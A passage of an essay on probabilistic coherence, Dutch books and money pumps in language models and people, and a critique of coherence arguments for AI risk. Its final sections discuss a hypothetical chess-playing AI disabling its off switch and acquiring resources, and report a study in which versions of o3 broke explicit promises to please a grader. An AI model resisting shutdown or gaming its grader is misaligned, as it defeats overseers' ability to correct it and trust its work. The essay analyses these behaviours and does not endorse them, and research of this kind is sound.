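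This measure treats a gap of ten percentage points alike wherever it falls. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score 0.05, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted a measure that is stricter near certainty. They imagine a trader who may move the forecaster's prices and who earns log(new price) − log(old price) on each statement that turns out true, and the same for one minus the price on each that turns out false. Against the 0.6/0.6 forecaster, the trader moves both prices to 0.5 and earns

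log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.041

whether or not it rains. By this measure, 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent from 0.01 up, since nobody's forecasts agree perfectly from one attempt to the next.

### Books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar showed each of 15 language models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and asked about each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date. A computer then searched for the best possible book against the models, meaning the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit.

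In one set of answers, the probabilities were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one makes (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit of face value for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. An agent with credences of 0.502 in rain and 0.502 in no rain would score 0.002 on this measure, and one with credences of 0.7 and 0.7 would score 0.2. The losses are hypothetical because nobody can actually trade against the models' answers, and the researchers treat the profits as a measure of incoherence.

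Most of the detailed experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Random variation explains little of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. Adding questions about two stocks at once made the book more profitable. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. But when a single query covered all 14 events, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

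Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using forecasting questions about politics, business and technology. They looked for three kinds of book, in ten scenarios each:

- **Normalization:** the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date and 88% to there being none.
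- **Monotonicity:** a stronger claim should not be more probable than a weaker one. The same model gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to its controlling at least 75%.
- **Extensionality:** two descriptions of one event should have the same probability. The model gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures".

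The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues chose to record only whether a Dutch book existed, since anyone can enlarge its payoff by raising the stakes. Higher stakes do increase the payoff in pounds, but they don't change the face-value rate. Without that rate, violations of very different sizes count the same. Gemini's forecasts about Taiwan add up to 123%, a rate of 0.115, while its forecasts for the 2028 US presidential election, 50% for a Democrat and 55% for anyone else, have a rate of 0.025.

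When the answers come from separate chats, it is also debatable who is incoherent. No single chat contains both prices, so the case resembles the husband and wife who disagree about the rain. A company that let many copies of a model bet from one account could still face a sure loss, because the account would pay for all the bets.

### Small books and different wordings

Checking a large set of credences for every possible book can take an impractical amount of computing. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) therefore limits the bettor to books that involve at most a fixed number of propositions. With a limit of two, the bettor can exploit inconsistent credences in an event and its negation, or in two versions of one question. With a limit of three, the bettor can also use a conjunction and its parts. This search can miss books that involve more propositions, so its result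 is a lower bound on the full guaranteed profit.

Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 600 sets of related statements. The median guaranteed profit within a single question format was 0.024 or less for every model, below the 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had fixed in advance as worth pursuing. A later analysis compared answers to the same question in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one:

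| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across two formats | Propositions with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. On the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, its median loss was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a book on two prices. These books bet either on a statement and its negation or on two wordings of the same statement. A model would reach the maximum if, for example, it were certain of both a statement and its negation.

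Dragonevskiy offers an explanation based on how models learn to predict text. Suppose one group of writers asserts a claim and another denies it, and the first group writes 80% of the formal texts on the subject but only 20% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of text will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. Both numbers are correct as predictions of the text, but a bettor who can choose the style of the question can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8. The results fit this account, though Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after seeing the data and does not present it as a test of the explanation.

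### How much of its wealth an agent can lose

The books so far use credences held at one time. An agent whose forecasts will change in a way it can predict also faces a sure loss, by a version of Lewis's book. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate the largest fraction of its wealth that the agent can lose. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the probability the agent gives the event now and the average probability it expects to give it after the next update. The maximum sure loss is

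D / (1 + D).

Suppose an agent with £100 has a credence of 0.75 in rain on Sunday, but expects its credence to average 0.50 after Friday's weather forecast. D is then 0.25, and the formula gives 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, or £20. The bookmaker can take that £20 as follows:

1. Today the agent pays £60 for a ticket worth £80 if it rains.
2. It also receives £40 for a promise to pay, on Friday, whatever it then considers such a ticket worth. This is a fair price, since it expects the ticket to be worth 0.50 × £80 on average. The agent now has £80 in cash.
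3. On Friday it pays what it promised, and gets the same amount back by selling the bookmaker a second £80 ticket at its new price.
4. On Sunday the two tickets cancel out, so the agent ends with £80 whether or not it rains.

The limit comes from a rule that the agent must have enough cash to cover the most it might owe on the bets it has sold, ignoring any bets that offset them. If a ticket is worth s times the agent's starting wealth, the agent has 1 − sD of that wealth left and might owe s. The largest permitted ticket therefore has s = 1 / (1 + D), and the loss is s × D = D / (1 + D). Reason and colleagues prove that no other book causes a larger loss under this rule. Even an agent with D = 1 can lose only half its wealth in one round.

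For real models, they report a different ratio instead of this fraction, because sampling gives biased estimates of D. The ratio compares the average drift in a model's forecasts after an update with how widely the updated forecasts scatter, and it is zero for a coherent model. They tested statistical models, not chatbots. Plug-in logistic regression had a median ratio below 0.01, while the widely used program CatBoost had a median of 0.90 on regression problems.

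Errors in updating can also waste information when no one is betting. Filbry and colleagues had models identify an invented protein from up to six experiments, and the prompt gave their exact probabilities. With reasoning off, each of the five models gave the right answer a final probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. The experiment measures how much better the models could have done, and part of the gap comes from choosing less informative experiments.

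### Coherent credences can be worse

Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the differences in accuracy were small. Guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216 (always answering 0.5 scores 0.25). Paleka and colleagues had found a similar correlation in models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which exceeded 0.9 for some of their consistency checks.

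Neither result means that making forecasts coherent will make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they agreed. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimized it for, but not on others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues that for any incoherent forecasts, some coherent ones score better whatever happens, because the theorem concerns the total penalty over a set of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, then moves to the nearest coherent forecasts, 0.7 and 0.3. If it rains, the total Brier penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.18, as the theorem requires. But the penalty on the question about rain rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so someone who only needs the forecast for rain is worse off.

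Konek describes a bettor, Joshua, for whom becoming coherent leads to a worse decision. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of heads, and has a credence of 0.2 in heads but also 0.2 in tails. The best book against him takes 0.3 per unit of face value. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which nobody can book. Now offer him two options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
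|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he picks G while he is incoherent. After he changes that credence to 0.5, F scores 3.5 and G scores 2.5, so he picks F and does worse on average. He should have raised his credence in tails to 0.8 and kept his credence in heads the same. He can't tell which credence to change from the size of the book against him.

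Overconfidence can also hide the problem. A model that gives probability 1 to a false statement and 0 to its negation is coherent. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model gave answers close to 0 or 1 on most items, so its low scores within a format partly reflect confidence rather than good judgment.

The comparison by Reason and colleagues most clearly separates accuracy from coherence. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of their eight datasets. On every classification dataset, its incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate. They also compared two formulas for choosing which data to collect next. The formulas always agree if a model is coherent, but for eight approximate models they disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions. The incoherence ratio tracked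 how much incoherence distorted the comparison between options, but the loss from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy.

### Preference cycles and dominated options in models

Researchers have also tested whether models' choices fit a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, the models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the longer-lived isotope. In one case GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

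A model that ranks the options consistently might still produce a few cycles if it sometimes answers at random. The researchers tested a condition that any single ranking with independent random errors must meet. For example, if a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They still did so when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

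The study suggests that a model may draw on several consistent rankings. If it follows A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These choices form a cycle on average, but a trader can't tell from them which swap the model will accept next. The study included no prices or trades, so it shows inconsistent choices but not a loss.

Models' financial choices look more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets with stated average returns and risks. The models turned down assets with a lower return and a higher risk, and their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. Changing an option's position on the menu, or adding a third asset that was worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred an option,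 but changed its choice only when it was close to indifferent.

The two studies are compatible, because ranking two numbers consistently is easier than ranking jokes or lives. Buchanan and Foster also put the dominated option next to the one that dominates it. Elga's two bets are harder because the dominated choice is a pair of decisions, neither of which looks wrong alone.

### People who decide one thing at a time

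People go wrong on such pairs of decisions. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the results, 73% of people chose the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second.

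| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | +$240 | −$760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | +$250 | −$750 |

The second combination is $10 better with the same probabilities. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combinations ready-made, as in the table, everyone chose the better one.

The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), and 28% of participants chose the dominated combination. The share was higher in a survey about large imaginary sums. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of people evaluate such decisions separately. They also proved that anyone who does this will sometimes choose a dominated combination, unless their attitude to a gamble never depends on how much money they already have. The loss in this experiment is a missed better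 option, and nobody else collects the $10.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum calculated how much a trader could have made by money-pumping ordinary shoppers. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples for £11 in a week when ten pears cost £10, and ten pears for £11 in a week when ten apples cost £10. The first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers apples to pears, since the pears cost less, and the second suggests the opposite. A trader who could buy each fruit when it cost £10 and sell it to the shopper when it cost £11 would make £2, or about 9% of the £22 the shopper spent.

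They applied this index to two years of grocery purchases by several hundred households. Violations were common, but the typical index was only around 6% of spending. After allowing for errors in the data, they usually could not reject the hypothesis that a household was consistent. The 6% is again a loss that someone could inflict, and it may be an overestimate, since a shopper's tastes can change from week to week.

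Ruey-Ling Chu and Yun-Peng Chu actually made people lose money in experiments they reported in 1990 in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Many people prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one when they choose between them, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose someone prices the likely prize at £4 and the unlikely one at £5. An experimenter can sell them the unlikely prize for £5, swap it for the likely one, which they prefer, and buy that back for £4, leaving them £1 poorer and with neither prize.

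Chu and Chu ran such trades for real money, and the reversals almost disappeared after about three rounds. Participants saw their losses immediately and could trace them to their own answers. The grocery shoppers had no trader to show them how much money they could lose by being inconsistent.

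## Which cost the arguments about AI risk need

Chu and Chu's participants stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds of losing money. Some writers on AI risk expect something similar of advanced AI systems. They think that because inconsistent choices are costly, developers and eventually the systems themselves will remove the inconsistencies until the systems behave like expected-utility maximizers.

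### The argument in three premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this way in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that unless we can represent a system as maximizing expected utility, it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. His example is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time in taxis. Because an AI system might be able to rewrite its own code, Omohundro expected it to find and fix such faults in itself.

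The best-known later version is Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Bales reduces arguments of this family to three premises:

1. **Exploitability.** If an agent breaks any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. **Avoidance.** Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
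3. **Informativeness.** Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance together imply that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that these systems will act as if they maximize expected utility. The argument includes Informativeness because the conclusion would otherwise be of little use.

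The argument needs a further step to reach a conclusion about danger. Bales describes a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, wherever and whenever it is won, with no cap on the total. Suppose a program with this function expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that they will. Removing that chance would raise its expected wins by 100, so it will prefer to disable the off switch if it can do so by giving up fewer than 100 games. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that survival and resources are useful for so many different goals that we should expect most capable agents to seek them.

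### The costs in Yudkowsky's examples

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "dominated strategy" for most of the losses in the essay, but his examples involve different costs.

| Example | What the agent loses | Cost | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diner pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom | A penny | Money pump | Have no cycle of strict preferences |
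| A hospital administrator spends a fixed budget at inconsistent prices per life saved | Lives that the same money could have saved | Dominated choice | Use one price per life, if the spending options are small |
| A market-maker's prices for heads and not-heads don't add up to $1 | Money, however the coin lands | Sure loss | Set prices that obey the probability axioms |
| A gambler pays a penny to switch to a riskier gamble before a coin toss, and may pay another to switch back after it | One or two pennies | Dominated plan | Satisfy independence, or foresee the second offer |

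Nothing in the last column requires complete preferences. The diner can avoid going in circles and still have a preferential gap between two toppings.

Yudkowsky anticipates the complaint that the diner's penny isn't really lost, since someone else now has it. He replies that the penny can stand for the time spent moving slices around, which nobody gets back. So his argument does not depend on exploitation, and an AI system could suffer such a loss without meeting an adversary.

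The hospital example shows how much the conclusion depends on the options. The administrator cares only about saving lives. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could have saved more people with the same money. If he values children and pensioners differently, Yudkowsky says, either some fixed relative value fits his choices or he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

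This holds when he can divide the money finely but can fail otherwise. Suppose he can save ten children, ten pensioners, or four of each. Saving four of each is undominated, because each alternative saves nobody from one of the groups. Yet no relative value of the two groups' lives makes it the best option. If the lives count equally, it scores 8 against 10, and weighting either group more heavily favours the option that saves ten of that group. This is the same problem as the undominated cash in the discussion of Wald's theorem. Arbital adds the caveat that the options must be "small enough or granular enough".

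Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He refers readers to Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument that agents should weight utilities by probabilities. That theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over outcomes.

Omohundro's derivation has a similar gap. Thornley points out that it leaves out completeness, and so treats the absence of cycles as full transitivity. Omohundro's traveler wastes time in taxis because their preferences are cyclic, but a traveler with no preference between Berkeley and San Jose can stay where they are. The derivation also leaves out continuity.

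### Trying each cost in the premise

The conclusions we could draw about an AI agent that buys parts for a factory, for example, depend on which cost the Exploitability premise refers to.

If the cost is a sure loss, the premise is true only of credences. If the agent will bet at prices that match its forecasts of late deliveries, those forecasts must obey the probability axioms for it to avoid a Dutch book. This might help us predict how much the agent would pay for insurance against a delay, but it wouldn't help us predict what the agent wants, or therefore whether it would resist being switched off.

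The argument reaches a stronger conclusion if the cost is a dominated choice. If the agent's whole purchasing policy is undominated and the conditions of Wald's theorem hold, the policy maximizes expected utility for some set of credences. But the theorem doesn't apply if the agent has a preferential gap between cheap steel and steel made with lower emissions. Under Petersen's rule, the agent can keep this gap without ever carrying out a strictly dominated plan. The gap violates the completeness axiom, so the premise that violating an axiom leads to strictly dominated choices is false.

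The money-pump version of the premise comes closest to what the argument needs, because there are forcing pumps for cycles of strict preferences and, if preferences are complete, for violations of independence. Completeness is the weak point, because the steel buyer's preferences permit a loss but don't require one unless we accept Gustafsson's rule of precaution. His pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may escape those too.

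Continuity is missing for a different reason, which is that Gustafsson has only a near-pump for it. Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid even the near-pump. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. If an adversary promised the system an infinite benefit in return for £100, it would have to consider whether the adversary was lying, and whether another use of the £100 offered a better chance of the same benefit. Bales suggests either doing without continuity or keeping it as a simplifying assumption, without claiming to have derived it.

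If exploitation means any case where another party gains at the agent's expense, the premise is wrong about what the axioms do. The factory agent could satisfy all four axioms and still overpay a supplier who knows more about steel. An agent needs knowledge and good judgment to be hard to exploit in this sense, and no axiom supplies either.

The argument seems stronger than it is if "exploitable" changes meaning between premises. A very capable AI would plausibly be exploitable only rarely in the broad sense of letting others take advantage of it. But the results that support Exploitability concern money pumps, which are a much narrower kind of exploitation. If someone accepts Avoidance because capable agents are hard to cheat, the argument has not yet given them a reason to think such agents have no preferential gaps.

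### From "must" to "will"

Gustafsson's conclusions are about what rationality requires of an agent, while the argument about AI needs a prediction. Thornley points out this difference, which makes several replies to money pumps stronger or weaker.

Gustafsson thinks the coffee drinker who resolutely refuses every swap is irrational, but someone who only wants to predict the drinker's losses can ignore that verdict. Developers could likewise train an AI system to refuse round trips without first making its preferences transitive.

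Gustafsson's principle is that preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in even one possible situation. This may be right about rationality, but we can't use it to predict what an AI system will be like unless that situation affects how people build or use the system.

The shift also helps the argument in one respect, because a prediction concerns only how the agent behaves. If agents with preferential gaps behaved almost exactly as if they had none, their gaps wouldn't matter much. Bales and Thornley disagree about whether such agents would behave this way.

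### Losses that happen and losses that could happen

Bales's case *for* Avoidance starts from the amount of work that goes into making AI systems competent. Developers keep improving their systems, companies drop the weaker ones, and AI systems increasingly help with development. If vulnerability to money pumps makes a system less competent, this work should tend to remove that vulnerability.

But the effort responds to losses that occur. Suppose the factory agent places N orders a year, a fraction r of them set off some inconsistency in its preferences, and each such order costs L. The yearly loss is

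N × r × L.

If an inconsistency affects one in a million of ten million orders and loses £2 each time, the total loss is £20. No company would retrain a model to save £20. If a supplier discovers the inconsistency and triggers it 100,000 times, the loss is £200,000, which gives the company a good reason to act. A money-pump argument shows that L, the loss each time, is above zero for some possible series of offers. It doesn't show what r, the proportion of orders affected, is, because that depends on who the agent deals with.

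Someone also has to notice the loss, and a missed gain is harder to notice than a penny paid for nothing because it usually doesn't appear in the accounts. If the agent refuses both of Elga's bets, no money leaves its account, and an auditor would see the mistake only by working out what the pair was worth. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, can catch some of these cases. It often compares several attempts at the same task, so a model that sometimes accepts both bets will learn to do so more often. If the model refuses both in every attempt, the scores are all equal and it learns nothing from comparing them.

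The trainer also decides what counts toward the score, while all four costs (apart from sums of money) are measured by what the agent itself cares about. If a model has cyclic preferences among three typefaces but its choice of typeface never affects its score, training puts no pressure on the cycle. Training might even give a model preferences that make it lose something it values, as long as the result scores well.

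### Is it worth being consistent?

Bales argues that advanced AI will probably not fully satisfy the axioms, because the benefits of doing so are smaller than they look and the drawbacks larger. An agent loses nothing to a money pump that nobody runs, and someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system has other methods that don't require a flaw in its preferences. Employers rely on economic power, fraudsters on false information, and investors on knowing more than the people they trade with.

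Becoming consistent takes effort that could go into something else, such as better financial reasoning, which might protect the system from more losses. It also takes computation, and if an agent distinguishes enough states and acts, no practical amount will find the option with the highest expected utility every time. The agent can use a coarser description of the world, but it may then miss things that matter.

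Bales supports this with the example of company boards. Boards work under strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles:

| Board member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a three-member board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob for Z over X. The board's preferences are therefore cyclic even though each member's are transitive. Democracies can similarly return to earlier policies when successive governments reverse each other's decisions.

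Boards may survive because they seldom reopen settled questions and outsiders rarely control their agendas. They would then avoid the loss without removing the cycle, a possibility that Avoidance leaves out. Bales offers this example only as suggestive evidence, along with the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. Humans may do worse because an agent that notices more distinctions has more ways to be inconsistent.

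### Can the premise be saved?

Omohundro would answer that an AI system, unlike a board, can repair itself. But an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no obvious repair to make. Any transitive successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to replace C with A, even though the original agent prefers C. The original agent might prefer a successor that keeps the cyclic preferences but refuses to trade in circles. So being able to rewrite itself lets the agent stop the loss, but doesn't necessarily give it a reason to become an expected-utility maximizer.

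Adversaries are a better source of pressure. Anyone with a copy of an AI system can try millions of offers on it and keep the ones that work, which raises r in the formula above from almost nothing to whatever the adversary can manage. Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by this kind of search. Their results suggest that adversaries will mostly find errors of judgment, and that fixing one weakness can leave others open. So even strong adversarial pressure doesn't guarantee an unexploitable system, and the pressure falls on whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, which may have nothing to do with the axioms.

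Perhaps approximate consistency is enough. Bales accepts a weaker form of Avoidance, on which development pushes AI systems toward expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, and it would help predict how the factory agent buys steel, but it is less helpful for predicting whether the agent would resist shutdown or seize resources. Opportunities to do so are rare and unlike most of its training, so experience does the least to make its choices there consistent. An agent that reasons well in familiar cases may also be consistent in unfamiliar ones, but the money pumps don't establish that it generalizes this way.

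Yudkowsky answers the computing problem differently. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argues that if an AI is much more intelligent than we are, we won't be able to see its remaining mistakes, so it will look coherent *to us*. But whether we can see a mistake depends on how hard we look. Researchers exposed KataGo's blind spots by searching for them.

### Every behavior maximizes something

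Even if Exploitability and Avoidance are both true, we still wouldn't know what an advanced AI system would do, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Rohin Shah made this objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if the utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it performs and 0 to every other course of events.

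Someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Bales notes that we can describe this person in the same way, as liking bananas best at the first swap, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third. Under that description, the person's preferences are not cyclic.

This is a problem for Exploitability as well as Informativeness. If "an apple after three swaps" can be better than "an apple and three pennies with no swaps", the person hasn't lost anything by their own standards. Calling it a loss assumes that they care about fruit and money and not about the time or the number of swaps. Every money pump and every dominance claim needs an assumption like this. We have to know something about what an agent values to recognize a loss, so we can't use coherence to establish that it has a utility function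 before asking what it values.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argues that an agent that cares about pizza and pennies, and sees itself losing pennies, would do better by its own standards if it changed, even though an outsider can always invent a utility function that fits its behavior. As the agent removes its inconsistencies one by one, it should pursue some set of goals more effectively. Grace claims only that inconsistent agents do worse in *some* situations, and acknowledges that those situations may never arise.

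I think Grace is right that there is such a force, but it has to act on something.

The twitching robot doesn't care about pennies, so losing them gives it no reason to change. The force can make an agent that already has goals pursue them more consistently, but it can't give goals to an agent that has none. It also doesn't determine which goals an agent has. As Arbital points out, the diner can escape the cycle with any of six strict rankings of the three toppings. In 2023 Shah told Thornley that coherence theorems alone can't support an argument for AI risk. The argument also needs reasons to expect that AI systems will be goal-directed, and Shah thought there were plausible ones that don't use coherence.

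Even a goal-directed system can have a harmless utility function. For example, a trading program could get utility 1 for doing what a pure profit-maximizer would do if that is legal, 1 for making no trade if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The program satisfies all four axioms and may trade very well, but it gains no utility from breaking the law to make more money. Training such a program is hard because profits can be measured every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. This makes it much easier to reward profits than lawful conduct, so the program's safety depends on the goals that its training produces.

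### Goals that come from training

Many arguments for AI risk start from those goals and don't rely on coherence. A system can behave as intended in training for the wrong reason, then stop doing so when circumstances change. For example, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was.

A language model might similarly learn to aim at whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and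 the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. On 14 coding tests about matters such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided with the grader over other authorities more often, on average, as the run went on. Their choices between two authorities that weren't graders changed comparatively little.

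Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and training runs, so the next question is which features of training matter.

Selection could favor reasoning about the grader. Suppose a model reasons this way in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 60% of the others. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success rate, the odds of this reasoning grow by a factor of 0.8 / 0.6 per round. After 16 rounds, it appears in about half of all attempts.

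*Physics of RL* develops a more detailed toy model, in which a system can reason about the grader or use skills specific to each task. Both approaches improve with practice, and what the system learns on one task can carry over to others. On a single task, reasoning about the grader can win by starting out more successful or by improving faster. Adding more varied tasks helps it further if it carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills do, so it can come to dominate even if it was very rare at first. The paper calls some of the model's assumptions possibly unrealistic, including the assumption that practice at one approach never improves the other.

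Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure such pressures in real training runs. The method breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures that cause it, and its developers have checked it on several training setups. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) names two central questions for this work: whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail. A model could have misaligned preferences whether or not it satisfies the axioms.

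The pressure in these studies comes from lost reward. As with dominance, the comparison is with other things the model could have done, but here the grader does the scoring. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that wants the grader's approval, and correctly predicts what the grader wants, gets a high score, so training cannot penalize its motive. The motive becomes a problem when the grader is mistaken or absent, or when the model can take control of the grading.

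The most serious dangers still require some consistency, because a system whose aims changed every hour could hardly carry out a long plan to gain power. But a system's aims need only be stable enough for it to finish the plan. A system with a preferential gap between two kinds of steel, or cyclic preferences among typefaces, could be just as dangerous as a fully coherent one.

Whether such a system would resist shutdown depends on what its goal covers. A model whose goal covers only its score on the current task has little reason to resist being switched off afterward, while one whose goal covers all its future scores has the same reason to resist as the chess program. Both models can satisfy all four axioms. The o3 experiments don't distinguish them either, because a model would side with the grader whether it sought approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified.
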